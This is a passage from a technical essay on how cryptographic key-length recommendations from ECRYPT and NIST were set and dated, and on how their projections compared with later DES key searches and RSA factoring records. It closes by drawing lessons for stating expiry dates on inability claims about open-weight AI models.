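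Blaze and colleagues considered only attackers who try every key. They admitted that cryptographers would call this assumption rash, and that many would recommend keys at least twice as long as those needed to resist exhaustive search.

### The ECRYPT updates

ECRYPT was a series of European research networks in cryptology, and its reports on key lengths appeared between 2004 and 2018. ECRYPT II, the second network, judged in 2012 that the attacker classes of 1996 were still largely valid, and updated the key lengths:

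| Attacker | Budget | Bits needed, 1996 study | Bits needed, ECRYPT II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker with PCs | $0 | 45 | 58 |
| Hacker with an FPGA | $400 | 50 | 63 |
| Hacker with malware | $0 | – | 77 |
| Small organisation | $10,000 | 55 | 69 |
| Medium organisation | $300,000 | 60 | 69 |
| Large organisation | $10 million | 70 | 78 |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | 75 | 84 |

These minimum lengths protect data for only a few months. Most of the increase comes from adding about eight bits to account for cheaper computing. ECRYPT II also suggested adding five bits for graphics cards, which had turned out to be good at simple code-breaking, but it seems to have done so only for attackers with small budgets.

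The ECRYPT reports add an attacker who uses malware, which the 1996 study did not include. In 2002, volunteers had found a 64-bit key after nearly five years, using some 300,000 ordinary computers. A criminal could use malware to take over a similar number without their owners' consent. ECRYPT II cites an estimate that all the computers on the Internet could perform 2^85 operations a year. A worm could find a key of 56 to 64 bits even if it infected only 0.1% to 1% of them, used less than 1% of each processor to avoid notice, and survived for about a day before antivirus software removed it. ECRYPT II therefore set the key length for this attacker at 77 bits, about 20 more than for a hacker who uses only his own PCs.

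This addition shows that sorting attackers by budget measures their capability only if they have to pay for what they use. Someone who controls other people's machines and spends nothing now ranks one bit below an organisation with $10 million.

The update was less thorough than the table suggests. Eight bits correspond to 12 years of Moore's law, which takes the 1996 figures only to 2008, the year ECRYPT II uses to check the result. By 2012 the allowance should have been nearly 11 bits. ECRYPT II also notes that inflation of 5% a year would have doubled the budgets in 15 years, but leaves them unchanged. The key needed against a medium organisation is no longer than the one needed against a small organisation, although 30 times as much money should add about five bits. This is probably partly because the 1996 figure for the corporate department was low.

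None of these mistakes would matter to someone with a 128-bit key, but they show how easily a table of attackers becomes outdated, even when experts revise it every year.

The budgets also apply only to symmetric keys. For RSA, ECRYPT II assumed that a 512-bit key is as strong as a 50-bit symmetric key and extrapolated using the running-time formula of the number field sieve. This method gives 73 bits of security for 1024-bit RSA and 103 for 2048-bit RSA, but it does not give the size of the RSA key that a $10 million factoring machine could break.

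### From years to tiers

ECRYPT II also listed eight security levels and gave rough periods of protection for the higher ones: up to four years for 80 bits, about 10 years for 96, about 20 for 112 and about 30 for 128. These periods don't hold against every attacker. An agency that can find an 84-bit key in a few months can find an 80-bit key in a sixteenth of that time, perhaps a week.

The levels are also further apart than the growth of computing requires. Moore's law calls for fewer than seven extra bits per decade, but each step from 96 to 112 to 128 adds 16 bits for ten more years of protection. ECRYPT II acknowledged that 112 and 128 bits were somewhat conservative, but kept them because well-tested ciphers already used those sizes.

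Later editions simplified the scheme further. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, sponsored the 2013 and 2014 reports. According to a summary on the mailing list BreachExchange, the 2013 report reduced the reader's task to deciding whether an existing system was still fit for purpose and whether a method was suitable for a new one. The Register (2013) reported that ENISA considered the ciphers AES and Camellia suitable for future systems, accepted triple DES only in old ones, and rejected DES altogether. According to the European Commission, ENISA then decided not to publish a 2016 edition, and the last of the research networks, ECRYPT-CSA, continued the work.

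Its 2018 report, known as D5.4, has three tiers:

| Tier | Symmetric key | RSA key | Elliptic-curve key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy, not for new systems | 80 | 1024 | 160 |
| Near term | 128 | 3072 | 256 |
| Long term | 256 | 15360 | 512 |

Accounts of D5.4 differ on when the near term ends. Smart and Thomé, who reproduce its table, put the end at 2026, ten years after a 2016 edition. Damien Giry, on the website *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation*, describes the tier as security for "at least ten years" and gives the range 2026–2028. The range probably reflects the two editions, since 2028 is ten years after the final report of February 2018. Ten years is a minimum on either reading, and neither date marks when 128-bit keys become unsafe. ECRYPT II had expected them to last about 30 years from 2012.

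The scheme also no longer includes named attackers. According to Lange's *Post-quantum cryptography*, the recommendations typically limit the attacker to 2^128 operations, and to fewer for legacy systems. The list of attackers is no longer needed because 128 bits is so far above the agency's 84. The extra 44 bits multiply the work by about 18 trillion, so even an agency a million times richer would fall far short, and it makes no difference whether the richest attacker has $300 million or $300 billion.

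The ECRYPT II partners also dropped exact years because they had little confidence in recommendations for more than about ten years ahead, particularly for public-key systems, since better methods tend to arrive in jumps. They estimated that the number field sieve factors a 1024-bit number some 1,000 times faster than its predecessor, the quadratic sieve. A year-by-year table is falsely precise if one discovery can change it that much.

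The main argument for the long-term tier is quantum computing, not a projection of budgets. At the pace of Moore's law, attackers would need almost two centuries to make up the difference between 128 and 256 bits. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, would in effect halve the length of a symmetric key, leaving a 256-bit key with 128 bits of security. Smart and Thomé think that even 128-bit AES would be too hard for a quantum computer to break, so the doubling is a precaution. The tier's 15,360-bit RSA keys match a 256-bit symmetric key only against ordinary computers, because a large quantum computer could factor efficiently.

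Tiers are easier to use than a formula, and a wrong assumption about attackers rarely changes the answer. But tiers are crude when longer keys are a burden. For RSA protection until 2040, Lenstra and Verheul's default settings give 3,214 bits, whereas D5.4 puts that date beyond the near term and requires 15,360. Users also can't substitute their own assumptions, since the tiers don't show which attacker would succeed against a shorter key.

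This is a good tradeoff for symmetric ciphers, but developers of open-weight models can't make it. They can therefore learn more from the 1996 attacker table than from the tiers that replaced it.

### One large computation, many victims

An alternative to listing attackers is to calculate a single price for everyone. *Using the Cloud to Determine Key Strengths* (Kleinjung, Lenstra and colleagues, 2012) gives a price of $14,700 for finding a DES key on rented computers in 2012. Blaze and colleagues had given a price of $38 in 1996, when computing was much more expensive.

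The $14,700 is the cost of finding one key as fast as possible on general-purpose machines. The $38 is the cost per key of a $300,000 machine that finds about 8,000 keys over three years of continuous use. An attacker who wants only one key still has to buy the whole machine.

The number of victims affects whether an attack is worthwhile. ECRYPT II notes that a machine costing $1 million should deter anyone who wants a secret worth $1, unless the machine yields a million such secrets. Blaze and colleagues thought spending $300 million would be hard to justify for a single target but entirely reasonable against DES, which organisations around the world used.

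Precomputation lowers the cost per victim further, because the attacker does most of the work before choosing a victim. She picks a message that she expects victims to encrypt, such as a standard file header. She encrypts it under some key, turns the result into a new key, encrypts the same message again, and repeats this many times to form a chain of keys. She builds enough chains to cover most possible keys, storing only the first and last key of each. When she later intercepts the message encrypted under a victim's key, she continues the chain from there until she reaches a stored last key. She then recomputes that chain from its first key and finds the victim's key in it.

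*Exhaustive Key Search of the DES* (Quisquater and Standaert, 2005) showed how to attack DES this way. Smart and Thomé report its estimate that the preparation takes a week on a $12,000 device, after which a $12 chip can find any DES key in half an hour. ECRYPT II calculated that without this preparation, one cheap FPGA would need about 9.5 years to try every DES key.

The first key costs the attacker about $12,000. If the chip runs for a year, it finds some 17,500 keys, and the average cost falls to about 70 cents, excluding electricity and storage. The attacker can also give the stored chains away, so that a hacker with $12 has an ability that someone else paid for, much as people who download a model with its safeguards already removed avoid the cost of removing them. A table that assigns each attacker a separate budget doesn't account for this sharing.

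Public-key systems can have the same weakness if their users share a component. In Diffie–Hellman key exchange, two computers agree on a secret over an open connection, using a large prime number that can be public. Many servers used the same few primes. The Logjam paper, published in 2015 by David Adrian and colleagues, showed that most of the work of an attack depends only on the prime. After a week of computation on one 512-bit prime, the researchers could break individual connections that used it in about a minute each. RSA users are less exposed because each has a different number to factor.

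An attacker who doesn't care whose key they find, and has messages encrypted under a million different keys, needs only about a millionth as many random guesses to find one of the keys. ECRYPT II describes attacks that combine this advantage with precomputation. Against 128-bit keys, an attacker with messages under 2^43 different keys, about nine trillion, could recover one key with roughly 2^85 steps of preparation and 2^84 steps afterwards. Against 80-bit keys, about 100 million targets would reduce each stage to roughly 2^53 steps, fewer than a full search for a single DES key requires.

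128 bits remain adequate for most individual users, because the attacker would have to collect nine trillion keys and can't choose which one she breaks. An organisation responsible for a very large number of keys has more reason to worry, since the attacker may break any one of them. ECRYPT II's rule of thumb for such attacks is to double the key length.

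## How NIST attaches dates to security strengths

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes cryptographic standards for the US government, sorts systems by security level and announces the date on which each level stops being good enough. It doesn't give users a formula or a list of attackers. Federal agencies must follow these rules for sensitive but unclassified information, and other organisations may adopt them voluntarily.

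NIST spreads the rules over several documents. Special Publication (SP) 800-57 Part 1 covers the security-strength levels and their long-range dates, and SP 800-131A covers which algorithms agencies may use and until when. Internal Report (IR) 8547 covers replacing the public-key systems that a quantum computer could break.

### One date for each strength

NIST calls a security level a "security strength". Barker (2020), in *Recommendation for Key Management*, the fifth revision of SP 800-57 Part 1, matches each strength with the systems that provide it and sets dates for protecting new data:

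| Strength in bits | Symmetric cipher | RSA key | Elliptic-curve key | Through 2030 | From 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 or less | Two-key triple DES | 1024 | 160–223 | Disallowed | Disallowed |
| 112 | Three-key triple DES | 2048 | 224–255 | Acceptable | Disallowed |
| 128 | AES-128 | 3072 | 256–383 | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| 192 | AES-192 | 7680 | 384–511 | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| 256 | AES-256 | 15360 | 512 or more | Acceptable | Acceptable |

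A cipher's strength can be lower than its key length. Three-key triple DES uses three 56-bit keys, or 168 bits in total, but a known attack is much faster than trying every combination, so NIST rates it at 112 bits.

The RSA column is open to dispute, as in every such scheme. NIST rates 2048-bit RSA at 112 bits, whereas ECRYPT II rated it at 103, which implies about 500 times less work for the attacker. Because NIST sets one date for a whole row, an error in matching key sizes across systems also gives one of those systems the wrong date.

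Most applications combine several algorithms, and the weakest one determines the strength of the whole. If two computers use a 224-bit elliptic-curve key to agree on a 128-bit AES key, their messages have only 112 bits of protection.

The table contains a single deadline, the end of 2030. NIST gives 128 bits and above no end date at all.

### Protecting new data and reading old data

NIST distinguishes between applying protection, such as encrypting or signing a file, and processing data that is already protected, such as decrypting the file or checking its signature. Under the 2020 table, an agency may no longer encrypt anything at 112 bits from 2031, but it may still decrypt files it encrypted earlier. NIST calls this exception "legacy use", and without it agencies would lose access to their own archives.

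Legacy use gives the data's owner permission but doesn't protect the data any further. *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (Barker and Roginsky, 2019), the current edition of SP 800-131A, warns that the user must accept a risk that increases over time, since an attacker may already have a copy of the data.

### The algorithm security lifetime

The algorithm security lifetime is the estimated period during which data protected by a particular algorithm and key size stays secure. Barker's rule is that nobody should use an algorithm to encrypt data that must stay secret beyond that lifetime.

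Suppose an agency encrypts a file in January 2027 and has to keep it secret until January 2035. The lifetime of a 112-bit algorithm ends on December 31, 2030, four years too early, so the agency needs at least 128 bits. AES-128 is strong enough. But if the agency uses 2048-bit RSA to send the AES key to a colleague, the file has only 112 bits of protection and the agency has broken the rule. By the 2020 table, it would need 3072-bit RSA.

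The last acceptable day for encrypting data is the end of the algorithm's lifetime minus the time the data must stay secret. At 112 bits, that day was December 31, 2022 for eight-year secrets, and it is December 31, 2026 for the four-year secrets in Barker's own example. An agency that waits until 2030 to replace a 112-bit system will therefore spend years encrypting data that must stay secret after the algorithm's lifetime ends.

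The calculation requires knowing how long the data will remain sensitive. Barker cautions against underestimating this, because data has often stayed sensitive much longer than its owners first expected.

NIST can also retire an algorithm before the date attached to its strength. Three-key triple DES has 112 bits of strength, which should have kept it acceptable through 2030, but NIST disallowed it for new data after 2023. The date is therefore an upper limit on how long an algorithm of that strength stays acceptable.

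### Expert judgement instead of a formula

NIST's dates are expert judgement, and it does not appear to publish any calculation behind the 2030 deadline. Barker calls the dates projections and explains that algorithms weaken as computers and attacks improve, but gives no starting cost, growth rate or attacker budget from which a reader could derive them. In an appendix to the first edition of SP 800-131A (2011), titled "Decision Rationale", NIST gave reasons for particular decisions, such as extending a deadline for digital signatures, but no method for setting dates.

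Readers can still compare the dates with the open formulas. This table shows the last year in which each key would be adequate, using the default settings and, for Lenstra and Verheul's RSA figures, both of their ways of comparing attacks:

| Source | 80-bit cipher | 112-bit cipher | 128-bit cipher | 2048-bit RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, before its quantum plan | 2010, or 2013 at the user's risk | 2030 | No end date | 2030 |
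| Lenstra and Verheul, 2001 | 2013 | 2055 | 2075 | 2022 by equal computation, 2030 by equal cost |
| Lenstra, 2004 | 2018 | 2066 | 2090 | 2029 to 2040 |

The later years extend the formulas beyond the 20 to 30 years Lenstra and Verheul vouched for, but the results still indicate that NIST's 2030 date is reasonable for 2048-bit RSA and at least 25 years early for a 112-bit cipher. Moving from 80 to 112 bits adds 32 bits, which multiplies the attacker's work by about four billion. Lenstra and Verheul's default growth rates would call for only 13 extra bits between 2013 and 2030.

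One possible explanation is that a shared date has to suit the most vulnerable system in the row, which is RSA because factoring methods keep improving. Another is that NIST chose from a few standard sizes and wanted a generous margin. NIST hasn't published a calculation, so outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more.

This makes NIST's dates hard to correct. Unlike Lenstra and Verheul's formula, the table has no settings that users can change, so they have to wait for the experts to reconsider the dates.

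But judgement can take account of things the formula leaves out, such as whether suppliers have better products ready and how long customers need to install them. These questions have influenced NIST's dates at least as visibly as attackers' budgets have.

### How NIST retired 80-bit strength

NIST phased out 80-bit strength in stages. A copy of the older SP 800-57 table, posted on a blog as *NIST Security Strength Time Frames* (2012), lists 80 bits as acceptable through 2010, deprecated from 2011 through 2013, and, from 2014, disallowed for protecting new data. "Deprecated" means people may still use an algorithm, but the data's owner must decide whether to accept the risk.

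The three deprecated years served as a warning to users, and also gave some of them extra time at a strength that NIST already considered risky. In 2011, NIST explained why it extended a deadline for moving to 112-bit keys for digital signatures, which show who issued a document or program and whether anyone has altered it.

The same 2012 copy disallows 112 bits from 2031, so users had at least 18 years' notice. It includes no deprecated stage. In 2019, Barker and Roginsky left the details of the move to 128 bits to a future revision of SP 800-131A, but warned that 112 bits were already too few for data that had to stay secret for 15 years.

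The draft of that revision appeared on October 21, 2024. In it, Barker and Roginsky (2024) discussed both the move from 112 to 128 bits and the move to algorithms that resist quantum computers. They also proposed a schedule for retiring SHA-1 and the 224-bit hash functions, which reduce a message of any length to a short fingerprint.

### Why the quantum plan softened the 2031 cut-off

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic-curve systems at the key sizes now in use, so moving from 2048-bit to 3072-bit RSA would not protect against one. The lasting solution is post-quantum cryptography, which uses algorithms designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. NIST published its first three standards for such algorithms in August 2024.

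Three months later, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024), the first draft of IR 8547, withdrew the plan to disallow 112-bit public-key systems on January 1, 2031. NIST would instead deprecate them after 2030 and disallow all quantum-vulnerable public-key systems after 2035, whatever their key length.

| Version of the plan | Public-key systems covered | Through 2030 | 2031–2035 | From 2036 |
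|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-57, 2020 | 112 bits | Acceptable | Disallowed | Disallowed |
| SP 800-57, 2020 | 128 bits or more | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| IR 8547, draft of 2024 | 112 bits | Acceptable | Deprecated | Disallowed |
| IR 8547, draft of 2024 | 128 bits or more | Acceptable | Acceptable | Disallowed |
| IR 8547, final version of 2026 | All quantum-vulnerable systems | Acceptable | Deprecated | Disallowed |

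The stated reason for the change was that organisations would have to move to quantum-resistant algorithms during the same years. Under the old plan, an organisation with 2048-bit RSA would have had to install longer RSA keys by 2031 and then remove RSA altogether a few years later. Moody and colleagues report that earlier transitions took 10 to 20 years from the publication of a standard to its full adoption. Moving to longer RSA keys first would have used up money and staff needed for the move to quantum-resistant algorithms, which matters more.

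The extension leaves users exposed to ordinary attacks for five more years. At Lenstra and Verheul's default rates, an attacker's capability against a fixed RSA key grows roughly 140-fold in that time, equivalent to a loss of about seven bits of security. NIST did not publish an estimate like this, so the size of the risk it accepted is unclear. It did not extend the deadline for 112-bit symmetric algorithms, whose users do not face a comparable second migration.

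The 2035 deadline also comes from outside NIST. National Security Memorandum 10, a presidential directive of May 2022, set the goal of removing as much quantum risk as feasible by that year. The date is a target for finishing that work, not a forecast of when someone will build a quantum computer that can break RSA.

The draft does include one simple formula, Mosca's theorem. If data must stay secret for X years, the transition takes Y years and a code-breaking quantum computer is Z years away, an organisation has to start before X + Y exceeds Z. An organisation whose data must stay secret for eight years and whose transition takes ten is already late if Z is less than 18. But Moody and colleagues assign no value to Z, so the formula gives a reason to hurry but no date. Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a memorandum from the White House budget office,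 says only that such a computer may arrive in the coming decade.

### The final version and its exceptions

NIST (2026) announced the final version of IR 8547 on October 27, 2026. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that the final version keeps the general schedule of deprecation after 2030 and disallowance after 2035. Symmetric algorithms with at least 128 bits of strength can stay in use.

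The most important change is to stronger RSA and elliptic-curve keys, which NIST now deprecates after 2030 at every approved size (Ivezic, 2026, *NIST IR 8547 Final*). Under the draft, 3072-bit RSA would have gone from acceptable to disallowed with no warning stage.

Sensitive federal systems have less time. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), a June executive order, calls for high-value and high-impact systems to adopt post-quantum key establishment by the end of 2030 and post-quantum digital signatures by the end of 2031. Key establishment is the step in which computers agree on a secret key. It comes first because an attacker can store encrypted messages now and decrypt them later, while a signature used to prove identity only has to be secure when someone checks it.

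The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026) reports that the final version of IR 8547 reserves the years from 2031 to 2035 for lower-risk systems that are hard to replace. The old cut-off therefore applies again to the most sensitive systems, and it is stricter because longer RSA keys no longer satisfy it. Vought requires agencies to align their migration plans with IR 8547, so its schedule carries more weight than a technical report normally would.

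The agency with the eight-year file would now get a different answer. It could still use 3072-bit RSA in January 2027, because the file has to stay secret only until January 2035, but RSA would be deprecated for the last four of those years. If it encrypted a similar file in January 2028, that file would have to stay secret until 2036, and no RSA key would be long enough. The hospital can't rely on RSA at all, because its data must stay secret until 2046.

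### Moving the dates into one document

NIST may soon remove the dates from SP 800-57. The draft of its sixth revision, released on December 5, 2025, omits the time frames and refers readers to SP 800-131A instead (Barker and Barker, 2025). This would let NIST change a date without reissuing a long manual on key management, and users would be less likely to find conflicting dates.

It could also leave a temporary gap. The 2019 edition of SP 800-131A mentions the move to 128 bits but leaves the schedule to its successor. If NIST completes the new SP 800-57 first, readers who follow its reference to SP 800-131A won't yet find the timetable there.

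IR 8547 is the only one of the three drafts that NIST is known to have completed by December 2026. Comments on the sixth revision of SP 800-57 closed on February 5, and NIST's website still listed it as a draft in March. The website also listed Barker and Roginsky's third revision of SP 800-131A as a draft in April. Either revision could have changed status since.

The 2020 edition of SP 800-57 is now out of date on two points. Its table bans 2048-bit RSA from 2031, but lower-risk systems may now keep using it through 2035. The table also gives no end date for 3072-bit RSA, which NIST will disallow after 2035.

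### What a developer could borrow

NIST's system works without an agreed formula because its public dates let suppliers and users prepare years ahead, its deprecated stage requires the data's owner to make a decision before the ban takes effect, and NIST revises the dates as circumstances change. NIST published editions of SP 800-131A in 2011, 2015 and 2019, and a draft revision in 2024. The timetable isn't fixed, but each recent edition has announced subjects for the next.

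A developer who makes an inability claim about an open-weight model could likewise state a date until which the claim is meant to hold, name an earlier date after which users should treat it with caution, and commit to repeating its tests before then. None of this requires AI researchers to agree on a unit for measuring attacks.

But a developer's dates would need more support than NIST gives its own. NIST doesn't sell the encryption products it regulates, whereas a developer benefits from setting a late expiry date for its own claim. NIST has also extended deadlines for practical reasons, and a developer would be tempted to do the same. If the developer published its assumed attacker budget and growth rates, as Lenstra and Verheul did, outsiders could check whether a new date reflects new evidence.

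An expiry date also has less effect on a model than on a cipher. Agencies can protect new data with a stronger algorithm after NIST disallows an old one. When an inability claim expires, the developer can stop using it to justify further releases, but it can't recall the weights that people have already downloaded.

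## How the projections compared with the attacks that followed

Lenstra and Verheul published their formula a quarter of a century ago, so its rates can now be compared with real attacks. Keys of the recommended length have held up well because public factoring methods improved far more slowly than the formula assumed, and the price of ordinary rented computing also fell more slowly for at least part of that time. But several other systems failed suddenly, and their users could not have foreseen this from any yearly rate.

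### Machines that search for DES keys

DES has the longest record of attack costs. Exhaustive search is still the practical attack, so changes in cost mostly reflect changes in machines. The table compares the machines in Lenstra's unit, the dollar-day. The last column starts from the 1980 estimate and halves the cost every 18 months.

| Year | Machine | Price | Average time per key | Dollar-days | Dollar-days at an 18-month halving |
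|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Diffie and Hellman's proposal | $20 million | 12 hours | 10 million | 400 million |
| 1980 | Corrected version | $50 million | 2 days | 100 million | 100 million |
| 1993 | Wiener's design | $1 million | 3.5 hours | 146,000 | 246,000 |
| 1998 | EFF machine | $130,000 | 112 hours | 607,000 | 24,000 |
| 2006 | COPACOBANA | $10,000 | 6.4 days | 64,000 | 600 |

The 1977 proposal was too optimistic. Its correction three years later raised the estimated cost tenfold, although cheaper chips should have cut it to a quarter over that time. Wiener's 1993 design fits the trend well, but as far as the public knows, neither it nor the two earlier designs were ever built. The 1998 machine built by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, cost about 25 times as much per key as the trend predicts, and COPACOBANA, built by university researchers,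 cost about 100 times as much.

Published figures for the EFF machine's average search time differ. Rambus' *DES Key Search*, a page about the machine's design, gives a total project cost of under $250,000, mostly for one-time research and design, and a speed of more than 92 billion keys a second. At that speed, the machine needs 4.5 days to test half of all DES keys. This agrees with the average in the Internet Engineering Task Force's *Security Implications of Using the Data Encryption Standard (DES)* and is close to the 112 hours in the table. Smart and Thomé give 22 hours, but that can't be the average, because the machine could test only about a tenth of the keys in that time.

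Lenstra and Verheul had noticed that the EFF machine was about 24 times slower than their rate predicted for its price. They repeated the explanation that the project was so small that doubling its budget would have quadrupled its speed. If that relationship had held for budgets up to $1 million, a machine at that price would have found a key in about two hours. Their rate predicted 0.6 hours, so the discrepancy would have shrunk to a factor of three.

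COPACOBANA's gap from the projection has a similar explanation. Its builders used FPGAs, whereas the 1980 estimate assumed custom chips bought in bulk. At Blaze and colleagues' 1995 prices, custom chips tested about 130 times as many keys per dollar as FPGAs, enough to explain the whole gap. The two machines are therefore better evidence of how much small attackers overpay than of a slowdown in hardware progress.

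Cloud prices are better evidence of a slowdown, because Kleinjung and colleagues priced the same software on the same company's computers. They found that Amazon's prices had fallen three- to sixfold since 2008, depending on contract length, and considered this close to Moore's law. The decline then slowed. Between 2012 and 2018 the price per DES key fell only 3.3-fold, from $14,700 to $4,500, whereas halving every 18 months would have cut it 16-fold.

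But an attacker could reduce the cost by optimising the code, buying computers instead of renting them, or using special-purpose hardware. Kleinjung and colleagues avoided heavy optimisation so that others could repeat the measurement later, and they estimated that owning the computers would cost at most half as much as renting them. Special-purpose hardware was cheaper still. Over three years of continuous use, COPACOBANA would find about 170 keys at under $60 each, not counting electricity, whereas the lowest cloud price six years later was $5,865.

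There is little recent evidence. In April 2023 a reader named Hyunsoo Cha commented on the blog post *A DES challenge inspired by a conversation with Whitfield Diffie* (2019) that he had found the challenge's key in about 27 hours, for $40 of cloud time. He said searching every key would cost 1.5 times as much, or $60, so finding a key would cost about $30 on average. If this unverified claim is right, the cost of finding a key on rented computers has halved about every 15 months since 2012, faster than Lenstra and Verheul assumed. A price index for one type of computer can therefore show a slowdown even when attackers keep up with the old trend by switching to better equipment.

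For choosing a symmetric key, these discrepancies hardly matter, because even a 100-fold error is worth less than seven bits.

### Factoring records

Factoring records are harder to interpret because both hardware and methods changed. In the table below, the second-to-last column gives the last year in which a key of that length would have been adequate under the 2001 formula's default settings. The last column gives the number of years between that date and the public factorisation. Some of the record names give the length of the factored number in decimal digits, and others give it in bits.

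| Number | Bits | Factored | Reported effort | Adequate through | Years until factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-129 | About 430 | 1994 | 5,000 Mips Years | 1982 | 12 |
| RSA-155 | 512 | 1999 | Under 10,000 Mips Years | 1985 | 14 |
| RSA-768 | 768 | 2009 | Under 1,700 core-years | 1994 | 15 |
| RSA-250 | 829 | 2020 | 2,700 core-years | 1996 | 24 |
| RSA-260 | 862 | 2026 | 4,900 GPU-days | 1997 | 29 |
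| RSA-896 | 896 | 2026 | 30 GPU-years | 1998 | 28 |

DES was adequate through 1982 by the same standard, and volunteers publicly broke it 15 years later, in 1997. If the formula correctly compared the strength of DES and RSA, and researchers kept making comparable efforts, each RSA number should also have been factored about 15 years after the last year it was rated adequate. This held almost exactly up to 2009, but the gap has nearly doubled since then.

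LORIA's *Integer Factoring Records*, a list kept at a French computing laboratory, shows no new general-purpose record between December 2009 and December 2019. Part of this long gap may be due to lack of interest, since a record requires someone willing to devote the computing time. The work each factorisation took is therefore a better test of the projections than its date.

### The 829-bit record in the formula

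The formula can turn the 512-bit factorisation of 1999 into a forecast for the 829-bit one of 2020. The ratio L(2^829)/L(2^512) is about 37,400, so with the methods of 1999 the larger number would have taken

10^4 × 37,400 ≈ 3.7×10^8 Mips Years

The 14 halvings that Lenstra and Verheul expected from better methods by 2020 reduce this to

3.7×10^8 / 2^14 ≈ 2.3×10^4 Mips Years

Factoring RSA-250 took about 2,700 core-years on 2.1 GHz Intel Xeon processors, according to the team's announcement at LORIA. A core-year is a year's work by one processor core. If speed depended only on clock rate, a 2.1 GHz core would do 2,100 Mips Years of work per year under the 2001 convention for PCs, and the whole job would come to about 5.7 million Mips Years. That would be 250 times the formula's forecast, which works out to 11 core-years.

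The conversion is crude, but its main flaws make the gap look too small. A core from the 2010s does more work per clock tick than a Pentium II, so the true effort was probably well above 5.7 million Mips Years. Lenstra and Verheul also warned that their formula overestimates the work when the two numbers are far apart. Using the same software, Kleinjung and colleagues estimated that a 768-bit number takes 4,400 times as much work as a 512-bit one, whereas the formula gives about 6,100. Correcting for this overestimate would lower the forecast and widen the gap.

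Based on the 5.7 million figure, better methods reduced the work about 66-fold between 1999 and 2020. The work halved six times, or once every three and a half years instead of once every 18 months as projected.

Progress can be measured without the formula by comparing how long the same number took to factor at two dates. In 1999 the 512-bit number took at most 20 years of computing on a 450 MHz PC. Kleinjung and colleagues estimated that the software that factored RSA-768 in 2009 would factor the 512-bit number in three months on one 2.2 GHz core. After adjusting for clock speed, this is a 16-fold improvement in about ten years, and better processor design must account for some of it. At the assumed rate, better methods alone would have produced a 100-fold improvement.

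Progress was even slower over the next decade. The 829-bit number should be about six times as hard to factor as the 768-bit one, but factoring it took only 1.6 times as many core-years on processors with nearly the same clock speed. The work needed to factor a given number had therefore fallen about fourfold since 2009, again including the benefit of better processors.

Factoring methods still improved. Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm*, reported that their 795-bit factorisation took significantly less computation than earlier records had led people to expect, thanks to algorithmic variants and well-chosen parameters. But these were refinements of the number field sieve, which dates from around 1990. The 18-month rate was based on a period in which both the quadratic sieve and the number field sieve were invented,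 and no comparable advance followed.

Silverman's doubts about the rate look justified, though not for the reason he gave. He expected the obstacle to be solving the enormous system of equations at the end of the number field sieve. In the RSA-250 computation, sieving, the search for those equations, took 2,450 of the 2,700 core-years, so solving them took less than a tenth of the total.

If Lenstra and Verheul had assumed a halving every 42 months, their formula would have given 1,583 bits for 2020 instead of 1,881. Users who followed the original advice therefore used keys about 300 bits longer than necessary and lost a modest amount of speed.

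These calculations cover only public work, so they can't rule out a better secret method.

### The 1978 estimate

The inventors of RSA underestimated future attacks. In 1978 they estimated that factoring a 100-digit number would take a century, but researchers did it in 1988.

The estimate is more reasonable than this suggests. By Lenstra and Verheul's figures, the first 100-digit factorisation took about 30 Mips Years, so a single VAX from 1977 would still have needed 30 years. If the century referred to a computer of similar speed, better methods had cut the work only about threefold. The attackers finished so early mainly because they had faster computers and divided the work among many of them. A century of computing is therefore a poor measure of how long a secret will last if an attacker can use 1,000 computers at once.

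The 1978 estimate left out future improvements, and the 2001 formula extended the rate of an unusually productive period for decades. These errors suggest a way to bracket future progress, which is to estimate the effort once assuming no progress and once assuming the old rate. For the 829-bit number, the two estimates are 3.7×10^8 and 2.3×10^4 Mips Years, and the actual effort fell roughly midway between them on a logarithmic scale. Of these two assumptions, only the faster rate would have been safe for a defender to plan around.

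### The records of 2026

Two more numbers were factored in September 2026, both using graphics processors (GPUs). Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored the 862-bit RSA-260. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) reports that he ran the number field sieve with a heavily optimised version of CADO-NFS, the open-source program behind the 2020 record. The job used 4,900 GPU-days, worth about $414,000, and finished two weeks after the main computation began. AI coding agents helped to write and tune the GPU code. Lu estimated that sieving was about ten times cheaper than with the best previous public software.

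The 2001 formula implies that this factorisation should have taken about 3,700 Mips Years, less work than factoring the 512-bit number took in 1999. On that estimate, one old PC could have finished it in eight years.

Stephen Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, announced the factorisation of RSA-896 the same month. According to Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI* (2026), the company's model Claude helped move CADO-NFS to GPUs, and the computation took ten days on up to 2,048 GPUs, or about 30 GPU-years. Weis stressed that the algorithm was not significantly faster.

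The number field sieve formula works well for numbers this close in size. It makes RSA-260 about 2.6 times as hard as RSA-250. In Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, Emmanuel Thomé of the RSA-250 team expected a factor of roughly three. Scaled from Lu's result, the formula also predicts 35 GPU-years for RSA-896, close to the 30 that Weis reported. Its running-time estimates have thus been much more accurate than the assumed rate of progress.

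RSA-896 also allows a comparison in money, which needs no conversion into Mips Years. In 2012 Kleinjung and colleagues estimated that factoring it as fast as possible on Amazon's computers would cost about $100 million. At the price per GPU-day implied by Lu's figures, 30 GPU-years cost about $900,000, so the cost fell roughly 110-fold in 14 years. Lenstra's double Moore factoring law, which halves the cost every nine months, predicted a drop of about 500,000-fold, with cheaper hardware alone contributing a factor of about 750. The 2012 figure was partly an extrapolation and GPU prices vary, but neither could plausibly explain a discrepancy of several thousandfold.

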